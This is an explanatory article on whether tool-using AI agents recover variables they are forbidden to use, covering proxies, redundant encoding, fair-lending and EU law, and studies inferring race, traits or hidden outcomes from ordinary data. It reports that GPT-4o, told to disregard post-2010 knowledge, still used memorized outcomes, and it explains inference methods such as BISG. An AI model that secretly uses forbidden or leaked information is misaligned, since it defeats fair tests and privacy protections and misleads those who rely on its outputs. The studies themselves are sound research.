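# Do AI agents with tools rediscover variables they are forbidden to use?

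## What does it mean to forbid an AI system to use a variable?

An exclusion rule is any instruction, law or design choice meant to keep an AI system from using some piece of information, called the forbidden variable. Examples include a loan applicant's race, the name of the patient an anonymous medical record describes, the answer key to a test and next month's share price. Designers usually enforce such a rule by leaving the variable out of the data they give the system. This method suits statistical models, which take a fixed list of inputs and return a score. But many AI systems now search the web, read documents and write programs, so they can find or reconstruct information that was left out.

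Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications by predicting who will repay, and instructs it not to consider race. Each applicant's file lists their name, address, employer, income, existing debts and repayment history, but not their race. The system can search the web and write and run code.

Every entry in the file is a feature, meaning a piece of information about a case that a system takes as input or computes for itself. The ratio of debt to income, which the system can compute in one line of code, is also a feature. Race is a protected attribute, meaning a forbidden variable specified by discrimination law. The address is probably a proxy for race, because a postcode carries information about race where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods. A proxy can be a single feature or a combination of features. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*,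 Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) give the name on a CV as a single feature that can reveal gender, and a person's browsing history as a combination that can. The system is an agent because it pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its own actions. The search engine and the code it runs are its tools.

### Four readings of one instruction

"Do not consider race" has at least four possible meanings, and the wording does not settle which one the bank intends. Race may be *not supplied*: the bank leaves it out of the file. It may be *not recovered*: the agent neither looks it up nor infers it. It may be *not used*: nothing the data reveal about race influences the decision. Or it may *make no difference to outcomes*: applicants of one race get loans as often as applicants of another. (Researchers measure this last condition in several ways, for instance by comparing only those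 applicants who would in fact repay.)

Suppose the bank supplies nothing about race. The agent searches for an applicant's name to confirm her job, and one of the results is her profile on the website of an association of Black accountants. The agent has recovered her race by accident. It could also infer her race deliberately, with a short program that combines her surname and address with census tables to calculate a probability for each racial group.

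Race can also affect the decision without being recovered, which is called proxy use. Suppose the agent runs no such search and never estimates anyone's race, but fits a model to the bank's past loans and finds that postcode improves the predictions. In the past, loan officers called in late loans sooner in Black neighbourhoods, so postcode partly predicts how the bank treated Black borrowers. Information about race then influences the decision, even though no value for race appears in the agent's tables or notes. Proxy use is hard to measure because postcode also carries information about house prices and local unemployment, which affect repayment in their own right, and the model combines all of it into one number.

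Suppose the agent can no longer use postcode and decides on income and debts alone, weighting each only by how much it helps predict repayment. If 60 of every 100 white applicants and 40 of every 100 Black applicants clear the income threshold, approval rates will differ by 20 percentage points, although the agent did not use race. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes the same effect in hiring. An employer might define a good worker as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, that definition puts them at a disadvantage even when they outperform their colleagues in other ways.

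An agent can also satisfy a ban on unequal outcomes while violating a ban on using race. It could look up every applicant's race and lower the threshold for one group until the approval rates matched, which would mean using race in every decision. An agent could also come across an applicant's race on a web page and ignore it, as a loan officer who meets applicants in person is supposed to do. So inspecting the file can establish only that the bank did not supply race, and a table of approval rates doesn't show how the agent reached its decisions.

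### A rule for a fixed list of inputs

Leaving protected attributes out of a model's inputs and doing nothing more is called fairness through unawareness. Ceccon and colleagues call this policy ineffective because the remaining features still contain the missing attribute's information, which is known as redundant encoding. With an ordinary scoring model, though, it is at least clear what the policy applies to. The model computes a prediction ŷ = g(x), where x is a list of features that somebody wrote down in advance and that is the same for every applicant, so an examiner can read it. The US federal regulation on credit discrimination relies on this. In the current version, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau allows credit scoring systems to consider age under certain conditions and then adds, "Besides age, no other prohibited basis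 may be used as a variable."

With a fixed list of permitted features, an examiner can also test for proxies before anyone deploys the model. Ceccon and colleagues train a second model, ŝ = h(x), to predict the protected attribute s from those features. They score it by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score near 1 means that the features together reveal the attribute. The bank could then drop the features that reveal the most about the attribute and repeat the test.

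An agent has no fixed list of inputs. It starts with the applicant's file, x₀, chooses a tool call, receives a result, x₁, and uses both to choose the next call. After some number of calls T, it makes a decision ŷ = g(x₀, x₁, …, x_T) based on everything it has gathered. Removing race from x₀ does not limit what x₁, …, x_T can contain. The inputs also differ between applicants, since the agent may read two pages about one person and forty about another, and nobody can list them until the run is over. Some of them are new features that the agent computes during the run.

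A rule has to apply at a different point for an agent than for a scoring model. Whoever assembles a scoring model's data decides once what goes in. For an agent, the corresponding step is acquisition, when information first enters its working context through a tool call, and the agent does this repeatedly on its own initiative. A bank that wants to prevent its agent from recovering race has to control what the agent's searches return and what its programs compute. If the bank cares only about use, it can let the information in, but it then has to show that the information had no influence. The proxy test is also hard to apply to an agent, because there is no fixed x on which to train h.

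### Reasons for forbidding a variable

Most public debate about exclusion rules concerns discrimination law, the best-known reason for having one. Two other reasons matter as much for agents, and they require different interpretations of the rule.

One reason to forbid a variable is to protect privacy. A hospital that releases patient records without names wants nobody to work out whose they are, and the harm occurs once somebody does, even if no decision follows. Here, forbidding the use of identity means that the system must not recover it. European data protection law has moved toward this reading. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data such as ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. In 2022, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends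 to data that reveal such facts only indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. Under that ruling, an inference can itself amount to processing sensitive data.

The other is a fair test. An examiner who wants to know whether an agent can solve a set of problems hides the answers. An investor who tests a trading strategy on 2019 prices hides the 2020 prices, since a strategy built with them would look profitable in the test even if it earned nothing afterwards. The outcome reading is useless here, because a capable agent's answers should match the hidden answers and a good forecast should track the hidden prices. Agreement alone therefore cannot distinguish skill from a leak. The examiner needs assurance that the agent did not use the hidden material, and the most practical way to get it is to make sure the agent never obtained that material.

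### How the law treats proxies

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. A lender commits it by rejecting applicants because they are Black, or by rejecting everyone from certain postcodes in order to avoid Black applicants. Disparate impact means using a practice that is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on one group without a legitimate justification. The plaintiff does not have to show why the defendant adopted the practice. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for better-paid jobs, which excluded Black workers at a higher rate, and it could not show that either requirement measured the ability to do the work. In 1991 Congress added disparate impact to Title VII,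 the employment discrimination statute (Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*).

Neither theory exactly matches any of the four readings. Disparate treatment is close to "not used", but it depends on the reason for the decision. If a model relies on postcode because of old discrimination that nobody at the bank had in mind, a court may well find no disparate treatment. Disparate impact is about outcomes, but it permits a difference that the defendant can justify. The 20-point gap in approvals from the income threshold would be enough to raise the question of whether it was justified. Evidence that income predicts repayment would largely justify it, unless the plaintiff could identify another criterion that served the bank as well with a smaller gap.

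EU law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The Court of Justice applied both concepts in the *CHEZ* case (2015), where the proxy for ethnic origin was a neighbourhood. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district and at normal height elsewhere, citing tampering. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons relating to the residents' ethnic origin. If it had not, the practice could still be indirect discrimination, and the company would have to justify it.

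### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The US federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating it "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order required every agency to give low priority to enforcing laws that include this liability, and the Attorney General to repeal or amend the regulations that apply it to federally funded programmes. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers and job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, as some have done over hiring software. A 2015 Supreme Court decision also still allows such claims under the Fair Housing Act.

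For lending, the larger change came a year later, on 22 April 2026, when the CFPB published amendments to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The amendments took effect on 21 July. The regulation had included an "effects test", its name for disparate impact, since 1977, but the amended text states that the Act does not provide for one. Lawyers at Venable called this the most significant change to the regulation since its implementation in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

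The dispute over the change is mainly about how to read the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes. The CFPB argues that those words concern motive. It says the Act has no phrase like the Fair Housing Act's "otherwise make unavailable", which refers to effects, and that the old rule rested solely on congressional committee reports. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Some opponents pointed out that the Supreme Court had also found that a section of the Fair Housing Act with no language about effects covers disparate impact. The CFPB replied that the Court gave little explanation for that holding, and that the precedent the Court cited involved closely connected wording about effects, which the credit statute lacks.

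The other disagreement bears more directly on AI. The CFPB worries that a lender facing liability for outcomes will start to consider race when it designs its policies, in order to reduce racial differences in outcomes. In the terms used above, enforcing "no difference to outcomes" may encourage lenders to violate "not used". Opponents answered that the CFPB had given no examples of this. They also argued that intent is hard to prove, and that disparate impact matters most where an automated model makes the decision.

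The remaining rules in Regulation B govern inputs and use. A lender may not consider information that the regulation bars it from obtaining, and may not enter race as a variable in a scoring system. It may consider any other information it has obtained, as long as it does not use it to discriminate. Neutral criteria that work as proxies break the rule only if someone "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on the basis of a protected attribute. The new text does not address what happens if the lending agent built the postcode feature by itself because it improved the predictions. In that case, no person designed the feature to disadvantage anyone, and the bank may not know that it exists. An official who wanted to bring a case would have to find the intention elsewhere, perhaps in the bank's decision to keep the agent running after seeing the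 results.

The effect of the change depends on the type of loan. It leaves the Fair Housing Act and state law as they were, according to the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026). A bank whose agent handles mortgages can therefore still face a federal disparate-impact claim from a rejected applicant. If the same agent handles car loans, the bank faces much less risk, at least from the federal regulator. That may change, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued on 29 October 2026 to restore the old protections, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

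Several states have gone the other way. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has had a disparate-impact rule since late 2025, but the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, a concern the CFPB shares (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The states' position is not secure either, because the 2025 order also directed the U.S. Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides such state rules (National Association of Realtors, *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*).

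Since October 2025, regulations of California's Civil Rights Council have covered automated-decision systems in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected basis, and they make it unlawful for an employer to use an automated system or a selection criterion, including a proxy, that discriminates on a protected basis. The definition of a proxy does not depend on intent. Evidence that the employer tested for bias, or failed to, counts in deciding a claim, so an employer has reason to check what its system does as well as what information it receives.

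The European Union has gone furthest in separating the supply of a variable from its use. The GDPR generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin and other special categories. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, extends the exception to those who build or deploy any AI system or model, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but legislators restored the stricter test of "strict necessity", which the EU's data protection authorities had urged in January, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that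 the same amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The duties for credit scoring systems now begin on 2 December 2027.

The exception deals with a problem that fairness through unawareness creates. A bank with no data on race cannot tell whether its agent approves Black and white applicants at different rates. For most loans other than mortgages, American lenders may not ask applicants their race, so they often estimate it from names and addresses to check their own compliance. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could continue doing this. A lender may make these estimates with the same program that its agent must not run when it assesses an applicant.

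## Why does deleting a variable leave its information behind?

A bank that deletes race from its files removes only one record of it, because other data in the files also encode race. This is called redundant encoding. Computer scientists and lawyers described the problem in words before actuaries wrote down an equation for it.

### From redlining to redundant encoding

Early work concerned redlining, the practice of refusing financial services to particular neighbourhoods, usually because the residents are poor or not white. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied the rules that software extracts from records of past decisions, such as "applicants from this area are usually bad risks". They showed that these rules can still discriminate after every discriminatory attribute is removed from the records, because background knowledge can link the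 remaining attributes to the removed ones.

Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini illustrate this with New York in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, a longer version of the work. In the credit records, 25% of people across the city are in the bad credit class, compared with 95% of people in ZIP code 10451. The records don't include race, but census data show that 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are Black. Only 5 of every 100 residents avoid the bad class, so even if all 5 are Black, 75 of the 80 Black residents are in it. That is 94%, about 3.7 times the city-wide rate.

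Neither the credit records nor the census would show this on its own. Ruggieri and colleagues compare the method to identifying people in an anonymised dataset using outside information. They had in mind an auditor looking for discrimination, but an agent with a search engine can find the same census table while it assesses an applicant.

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) listed "discrimination based on redundant encoding" among the practices a fair classifier should rule out. They meant replacing an explicit test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice. They argued that deleting the Facebook fields for a man's sex and for whom he is interested in would almost certainly not hide that he is gay, because an informal study had predicted whether men were gay from the sexual orientation of their male friends. They added that the user,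 the advertising network and the advertisers might all be unaware of such an encoding.

Redundant encoding can occur without anyone intending it. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) brought this point into legal scholarship, arguing that some of the useful regularities data mining finds are existing patterns of exclusion. In his lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) added a practical difficulty, which is that accurate decisions often depend on factors that correlate with protected attributes, and there is no obvious point at which the correlation becomes too strong to allow. By 2016, computer scientists treated the matter as settled. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) dismissed fairness through unawareness in a single sentence, citing Pedreschi and his co-authors.

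### The guess inside an accurate prediction

Actuaries face a clear case of this problem because EU law forbids insurers to set prices by sex. In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) worked out what happens to a price when the insurer drops the forbidden variable and does nothing else.

Let Y be the outcome, for instance 1 if a borrower defaults and 0 if not. Let X be the permitted features and A the forbidden variable. The best prediction from X alone, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error, is the average outcome among people who have those features, written E[Y | X]. To see where A comes in, take everyone with one particular set of features and sort them by group. The average for the whole set is the average of the group averages, with each group weighted by its share of the set:

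E[Y | X] = Σₐ E[Y | X, a] · P(a | X)

The first factor on the right is the prediction for group a from a model with access to A. The second is the probability that a person with these features belongs to group a. The two sides are equal even though A does not appear on the left. So an insurer that predicts as accurately as X allows charges each customer the same price as if it had used X to estimate the probability of each group and then averaged the groups' prices, weighted by those probabilities.

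Lindholm and colleagues show this with invented figures for health insurance. Smokers in the portfolio file 36 claims over 157 units of cover, a rate of 0.229, which the insurer can calculate without knowing anyone's sex. But women account for 133 of those units and 32 of the claims, a rate of 0.241, while men account for 24 units and 4 claims, a rate of 0.167. Weighting the two rates by the 85% of smokers who are women and the 15% who are men gives 0.229 again. Among non-smokers only 30% are women. An insurer that charges smokers more is therefore charging them partly for smoking and partly for probably being women. (The same paper proposes a corrected price, which weights the two sexes identically for every customer.)

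The equation holds for every variable, even star sign, so it is not evidence that a model has singled out race. The guess affects the prediction only if people with the same features but from different groups have different average outcomes, and only if the features carry some information about the group. If star sign has no bearing on default, for example, it fails the first condition, because the group averages are all equal and the weights make no difference. The equation also doesn't imply that a model stores an estimate of anyone's race. Lindholm and colleagues call the inference implicit, and the insurer in their example only divides 36 by 157.

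### Two groups and a neighbourhood

A lending example shows how much of a deleted variable's information remains. Suppose a bank's applicants come from two groups of equal size, and 10% of the first group and 20% of the second default. The bank may not use group membership, but it has a neighbourhood flag that is on for 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. Suppose also that neighbourhood has no effect on repayment, so within each group people default at the same rate whether their flag is on or off.

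If the bank supplied group membership, the best model would predict 10% for the first group and 20% for the second, whatever the flag. If the bank supplied neither group membership nor the flag, the model would predict 15% for everyone. If it supplied only the flag, the prediction would depend on the flag. When the flag is on, 80% of applicants belong to the second group, so the equation gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. When the flag is off, the weights swap and the prediction is 12%.

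Now suppose there is a second flag, say for the school an applicant attended, with the same rates as the first, and that the two flags are independent within each group. Both flags are on for 64% of the second group (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% of the first (0.2 × 0.2). An applicant with both flags on is therefore 16 times as likely to come from the second group as from the first, a probability of 94%, and the prediction rises to 19.4%.

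| What the model receives | Probability of second group | Predicted default rate |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | 50% | 15% |
| One flag, off | 20% | 12% |
| One flag, on | 80% | 18% |
| Two flags, both off | 6% | 10.6% |
| Two flags that disagree | 50% | 15% |
| Two flags, both on | 94% | 19.4% |
| Group membership | 0% or 100% | 10% or 20% |

In this example, the flag has no influence until the bank deletes the group variable, and then it produces a six-point difference between applicants. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, calls this the proxy substituting for its target. He distinguishes this from a feature's capacity to serve as a proxy, which the flag had even before the deletion, because that capacity depends only on how well a feature predicts the forbidden variable.

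The model overestimates the default rate of the one in five members of the first group who live in the flagged neighbourhood, predicting 18% when their actual rate is 10%. Adding the second flag reduces the number of people in this position but makes the error larger for those who remain, as the 4% of the first group with both flags receive a prediction of 19.4%.

Deleting group membership does narrow the gap between the two groups in the example. Their average predictions differ by 10 percentage points when the model is given group membership, 3.6 points when it has one flag instead, and 5.3 points when it has two. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) shows, in theory and on several datasets, that leaving out a protected attribute can narrow the gap in favourable decisions with almost no loss of accuracy. Part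 of the explanation is specific to logistic regression, a common scoring method. When such a model receives group membership, it adds the same penalty to the score of every member of the disadvantaged group, which has its largest effect on people near the cut-off. The paper makes a good case for deletion when a model has a fixed and fairly uninformative list of features. The case is weaker for an agent that keeps adding features, because the gap in the example grows again with the second flag.

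Requiring equal outcomes while withholding the group does not stop a system from inferring the group either. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) builds on a result by Divol and Gaucher to describe the most accurate predictor that gives both groups the same distribution of predictions without seeing who belongs to which. This predictor needs two quantities for each person: the ordinary prediction, and a measure of how strongly the features point to one group over the other. A system that cannot see the group therefore satisfies the outcome reading of an exclusion rule most accurately by inferring the group and correcting for it.

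### Weak proxies add up

Few features are as informative as that neighbourhood flag. Informativeness is usually measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which a signal appears in one group divided by its rate in the other. For the flag it is 80/20, or 4. By Bayes' rule, each new signal multiplies the odds that a person belongs to the first group by that signal's likelihood ratio, as long as the signals are independent given the group.

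A much weaker signal might be a shopping habit found in 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Its likelihood ratio is 1.5, so it raises a 50% probability only to 60%. Ten such signals that all point the same way multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises the probability from 50% to 98%.

Ten weak signals rarely all agree, though. In this example, all ten point to the right group for only about 0.6% of its members. More typically, six point to the right group and four to the wrong one, which puts the probability of the right group at 69%. Guessing each person's group from all ten signals would be right about 73% of the time. With a hundred signals of the same strength, it would be right about 98% of the time. A long browsing history may contain a hundred independent signals, unlike a bank's application form. Dwork and colleagues had such histories in mind when they described group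 membership as "embedded holographically" in months or years of online activity.

These predictions depend heavily on the independence assumption. If everyone in the flagged neighbourhood attended the same school and nobody else did, the second flag would duplicate the first, and the predictions would stay at 12% and 18%. Real features overlap in this way to varying degrees, so a dataset may reveal less than its number of features suggests. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, a study of more than 7.7 million patients' health records, reports a result contrary to the theoretical concern. Some dependent features can also reveal more together than the arithmetic for independent signals predicts, so the only way to know how much a real dataset reveals is to measure it.

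Still, accumulation makes it hard to enforce an exclusion rule by banning suspicious features. In *Proxy Discrimination*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) list banning obvious proxies among ineffective solutions, because a system denied those will find less intuitive ones. Banning every feature with any correlation to the protected attribute would leave a lender with almost nothing to base a decision on. Tschantz observes that so many features can act as proxies to some extent that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag features that have little association with the protected attribute in general. A proxy's strength also depends on the population, so postcode may correlate strongly with race in one country and not at all in another.

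### Features that reveal nothing on their own

Some combinations are harder to find because each feature in them is uninformative by itself. Suppose a company has two warehouses of the same size, each employing equal numbers of men and women. At the first, all the women work days and all the men work nights. At the second, it is the other way round, so each shift also has equal numbers of men and women across the company. Neither a person's warehouse nor their shift predicts their sex by itself, but the two together determine it.

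The general form of this is the exclusive-or. Let A be 1 if exactly one of two fair coin flips, X₁ and X₂, lands heads, and 0 otherwise. After seeing either coin alone, the probability that A is 1 is still one half, because A also depends on the other coin. Each coin is therefore statistically independent of A, but the two together determine it.

An auditor who checks features one at a time will pass both coins. In their experiments, Ceccon and colleagues weaken proxies by repeatedly removing the feature most similar to the protected attribute. If similarity is measured by correlation, which is one of their options, both coins would score zero. Their test of all the features together can detect the pair, depending on the kind of second model it trains. A decision tree can learn the rule and would reach an AUC of 1. A linear model, which only adds up separate contributions from each coin,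 would stay at 0.5 however much data it had. A low score therefore shows only that this second model failed to recover the attribute.

Perfect exclusive-or patterns are rare in data about people, but milder versions are common. For example, Ashley was once mainly a man's name in the United States and later became mainly a woman's. Year of birth alone is a weak predictor of sex, but it considerably changes what one can infer from the name. An auditor who knows about such a pair can easily remove the information that only the combination reveals by dropping either feature. Finding such combinations is harder, because a file with 1,000 features contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples.

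### When the forbidden variable has nothing to add

Inferring A doesn't help a model predict the outcome, however many proxies it has, if the outcome and A are conditionally independent given X. This means that A adds no information about the outcome once the permitted features are known. The group averages E[Y | X, a] are then the same for every group, so the weights P(a | X) drop out of the equation.

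Suppose the two groups in the lending example default at different rates only because 60% of people in the second have unstable incomes, compared with 20% in the first. In either group, 30% of people with unstable incomes default and 5% of people with stable ones, which produces the original default rates of 20% in the second group and 10% in the first. Once the bank measures income stability directly, the best model predicts a default risk of 30% or 5% without using group or neighbourhood. The neighbourhood flag had been useful only because it roughly indicated group, which in turn roughly indicated income stability.

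*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a much stronger proxy. One permitted feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the protected characteristic and another has a correlation of 0.1, but expected claims depend only on the second. The best price therefore does not use the first feature, even though that feature would reveal the protected characteristic quite accurately. So being able to recover a protected characteristic accurately from the permitted features does not prove that a price uses a proxy for it.

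This suggests collecting better information. Hardt and colleagues want their fairness criterion to encourage features that depend more directly on the outcome than on the protected attribute, and Prince and Schwarcz list requiring more data among potentially effective strategies. But better information can widen the gap between groups, which is a drawback for anyone who also cares about equal outcomes. In the lending example, the average predictions for the two groups differed by 3.6 points when the model had only the neighbourhood flag. With income stability, they differ by the full 10 points, although the model no longer uses group membership. In the insurance example, the uncontroversial price likewise fails all three of the standard tests of fairness between groups that the paper applies.

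Conditional independence is also hard to satisfy. Lindholm and colleagues concede that their example is unrealistic. If the bank measures income stability with error, group membership still helps to predict the part it has missed. And if the recorded outcomes reflect past discrimination, as when loan officers called in late loans sooner in Black neighbourhoods, race may help to predict the record even among borrowers with identical finances. More financial data would not fix that, because the difference comes from how the bank treated people.

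When the forbidden variable A is a hidden answer key or a future share price, it is the outcome Y itself, so the best prediction of Y is also the best guess at A. A stops being useful only when the permitted material already determines the answer. The statement of a mathematics problem does determine the answer in principle, but a solver may fail to work it out, and the key would save the effort. The 2019 prices do not determine the 2020 prices, so a trading agent that found the later prices would always predict better by using them.

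## How well can forbidden variables be recovered from ordinary data?

Researchers have recovered hidden traits from Facebook likes, names, anonymous posts, résumés and X-rays. The models in the studies below had fixed data and no tools, so the results show how much a system can infer before it runs any searches.

A recovery rate means little unless we know how often guessing would be right. If 90% of a bank's applicants are white, a program that always answers "white" is right 90% of the time without recovering anything. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, therefore calls for comparing recovery rates with both a guess based on group sizes alone and a guess based on known proxies.

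### Likes, names and addresses

The best-known early result is in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). More than 58,000 volunteers provided their Facebook likes, demographic profiles and psychological test results. The researchers compressed the likes into fewer dimensions and used regression to predict each trait from them. Their models distinguished Black from white Americans in 95% of cases, gay from straight men in 88%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%.

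These percentages are AUCs, so the "cases" are pairs of people, one from each group, and chance is 50%. Identifying individuals in a population is harder. A model with an AUC of 88% might identify 80% of gay men but also wrongly flag 20% of straight men. If 5% of men are gay, only about one in six of the men it flags would be gay.

Income is harder to predict. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used likes and status updates to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans. The predictions had a correlation of at most 0.43 with actual income, so they explained at most about 18% of the variation in income. Both studies had to train a model on people whose traits were already known. Language models have since removed that requirement.

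For race, the usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which dates from 2008 and needs only a surname and an address. As *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains, it multiplies two numbers for each racial group r and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) · P(g | r)

The first factor is the share of people with surname s who belong to the group. The second is the share of the group's population that lives in area g. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans live in the applicant's neighbourhood, compared with 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The applicant is then four times as likely to be Black as white, so the probability that they are Black is 80%. As with the weak proxies above, the multiplication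 is valid only if surname and address are independent within each group.

BISG's measured accuracy depends on who is in the sample. *STRATA* (2025), which presents another method of this kind, cites a 15.1% error rate for BISG among Florida voters, although BISG missed 99% of people in the "Other" category. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, drew 2,500 Florida voters from each of four racial groups, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On this sample, BISG was right 68.2% of the time and identified fewer than half of the Black voters.

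Dasanaike then gave language models the same voters' names and counties and asked for their race, without any examples to learn from. Gemini 3 Flash was right 83.8% of the time and identified 81.7% of the Black voters. Part of the gain came from first names, which standard BISG ignores; with surname and county alone, the model scored 76.0%. The comparison may also understate BISG somewhat, because a county is a coarser location than the neighbourhood data BISG normally uses. But the county added only one percentage point once the model had the full name, so deleting addresses from a loan file would achieve little if the names stayed in it.

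The method works in other countries to the extent that names there indicate group membership. In a sample of Lebanese voters divided equally among seven religious sects, where random guessing would be right 14% of the time, Gemini was right 64.3% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 97.4% for Armenian Orthodox voters to 12.2% for Roman Catholics. In India it sorted people into four official caste categories with 74% accuracy in Bihar, where many surnames indicate caste, but only 57% in Rajasthan. Even BISG now needs less data, because *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the table of names by race with short lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write.

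### Posts and résumés

People also reveal personal information in text that doesn't include their names. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave language models comments by real Reddit users and asked them to infer the users' personal attributes. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey that describes the experiment, the test covered 520 profiles and eight attributes, including age, sex, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched the labels human annotators had assigned 84.6% of the time. The accuracy expected by chance varies by attribute, since sex has two common answers and place of birth has thousands. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human annotators, and they could still infer attributes after the comments had been run through anonymisation software.

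GPT-4 is now an old model, and later work suggests that more capable models recover more. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) built a profiling system on GPT-4 and reported accuracies of 85% to 100% for selected Reddit users. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) inferred attributes from stored conversations between users and AI models, then repeated the test on the same records with two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. Both recovered more attributes than the original models. The stronger models were also allowed to reason before answering, and the experiment does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of greater capability.

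Some employers remove names from résumés to prevent discrimination. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested whether models could still infer ethnicity and gender from résumés that had no names but kept sociocultural markers such as languages spoken and leisure activities. It scored the models by macro-F1, which combines the share of each group's members that a model finds with the share of its guesses that are right, then averages the result over the groups. A perfect score is 1. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 for ethnicity with all the markers present and 0.130 with none. Languages alone gave a score of about 0.97. Languages did not help it infer gender. That score stayed at 0.47, roughly what coin flips would give, unless the résumé also mentioned leisure or extracurricular activities.

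The experiment shows that languages are sufficient to reveal ethnicity, but other markers may be sufficient too, so deleting the list of languages might not hide it. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested this by holding the declared languages constant and varying the other cues. The models still recovered the target group at an overall rate of 0.757. Every model was perfect with the most obvious cues, while rates with the faintest cues ranged from 0.086 to 0.690 across models. These rates are not directly comparable with those from a forced guess, because the models could decline to answer. The nine models were also fairly small, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, so the results may understate what a leading model could do.

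### Masked companies

In finance, the forbidden variable is often information from after the forecast date. A language model trained on text up to 2023 may have memorized how a company fared in 2019, so testing its forecasts on 2019 news may measure memory instead of skill. This leakage can occur without tools because the model learned the outcome during training.

A model told to ignore what it remembers can still use it. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to disregard everything after 2010 and predict whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. Growth exceeds that level in about half of quarters. The model was right for 97.6% of quarters before the imposed cutoff and 98.0% after it, but only 40% after its actual training data ended.

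Many researchers therefore hide which company a text is about. In an early example, *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) replaced company names in headlines with "Blahblahblah", along with products that would identify the company, such as the Xbox. They then asked GPT-3.5 whether each headline was good or bad news for the share price, and simulated trades based on its answers. For Thomson Reuters headlines from the training period, masking raised the average daily return from 0.107% to 0.138%, whereas it should have reduced returns if the model had mainly been recalling price movements. Glasserman and Lin concluded that general knowledge about a company had distracted the model from what the headline said. The trading results do not show whether the model could still identify the masked companies.

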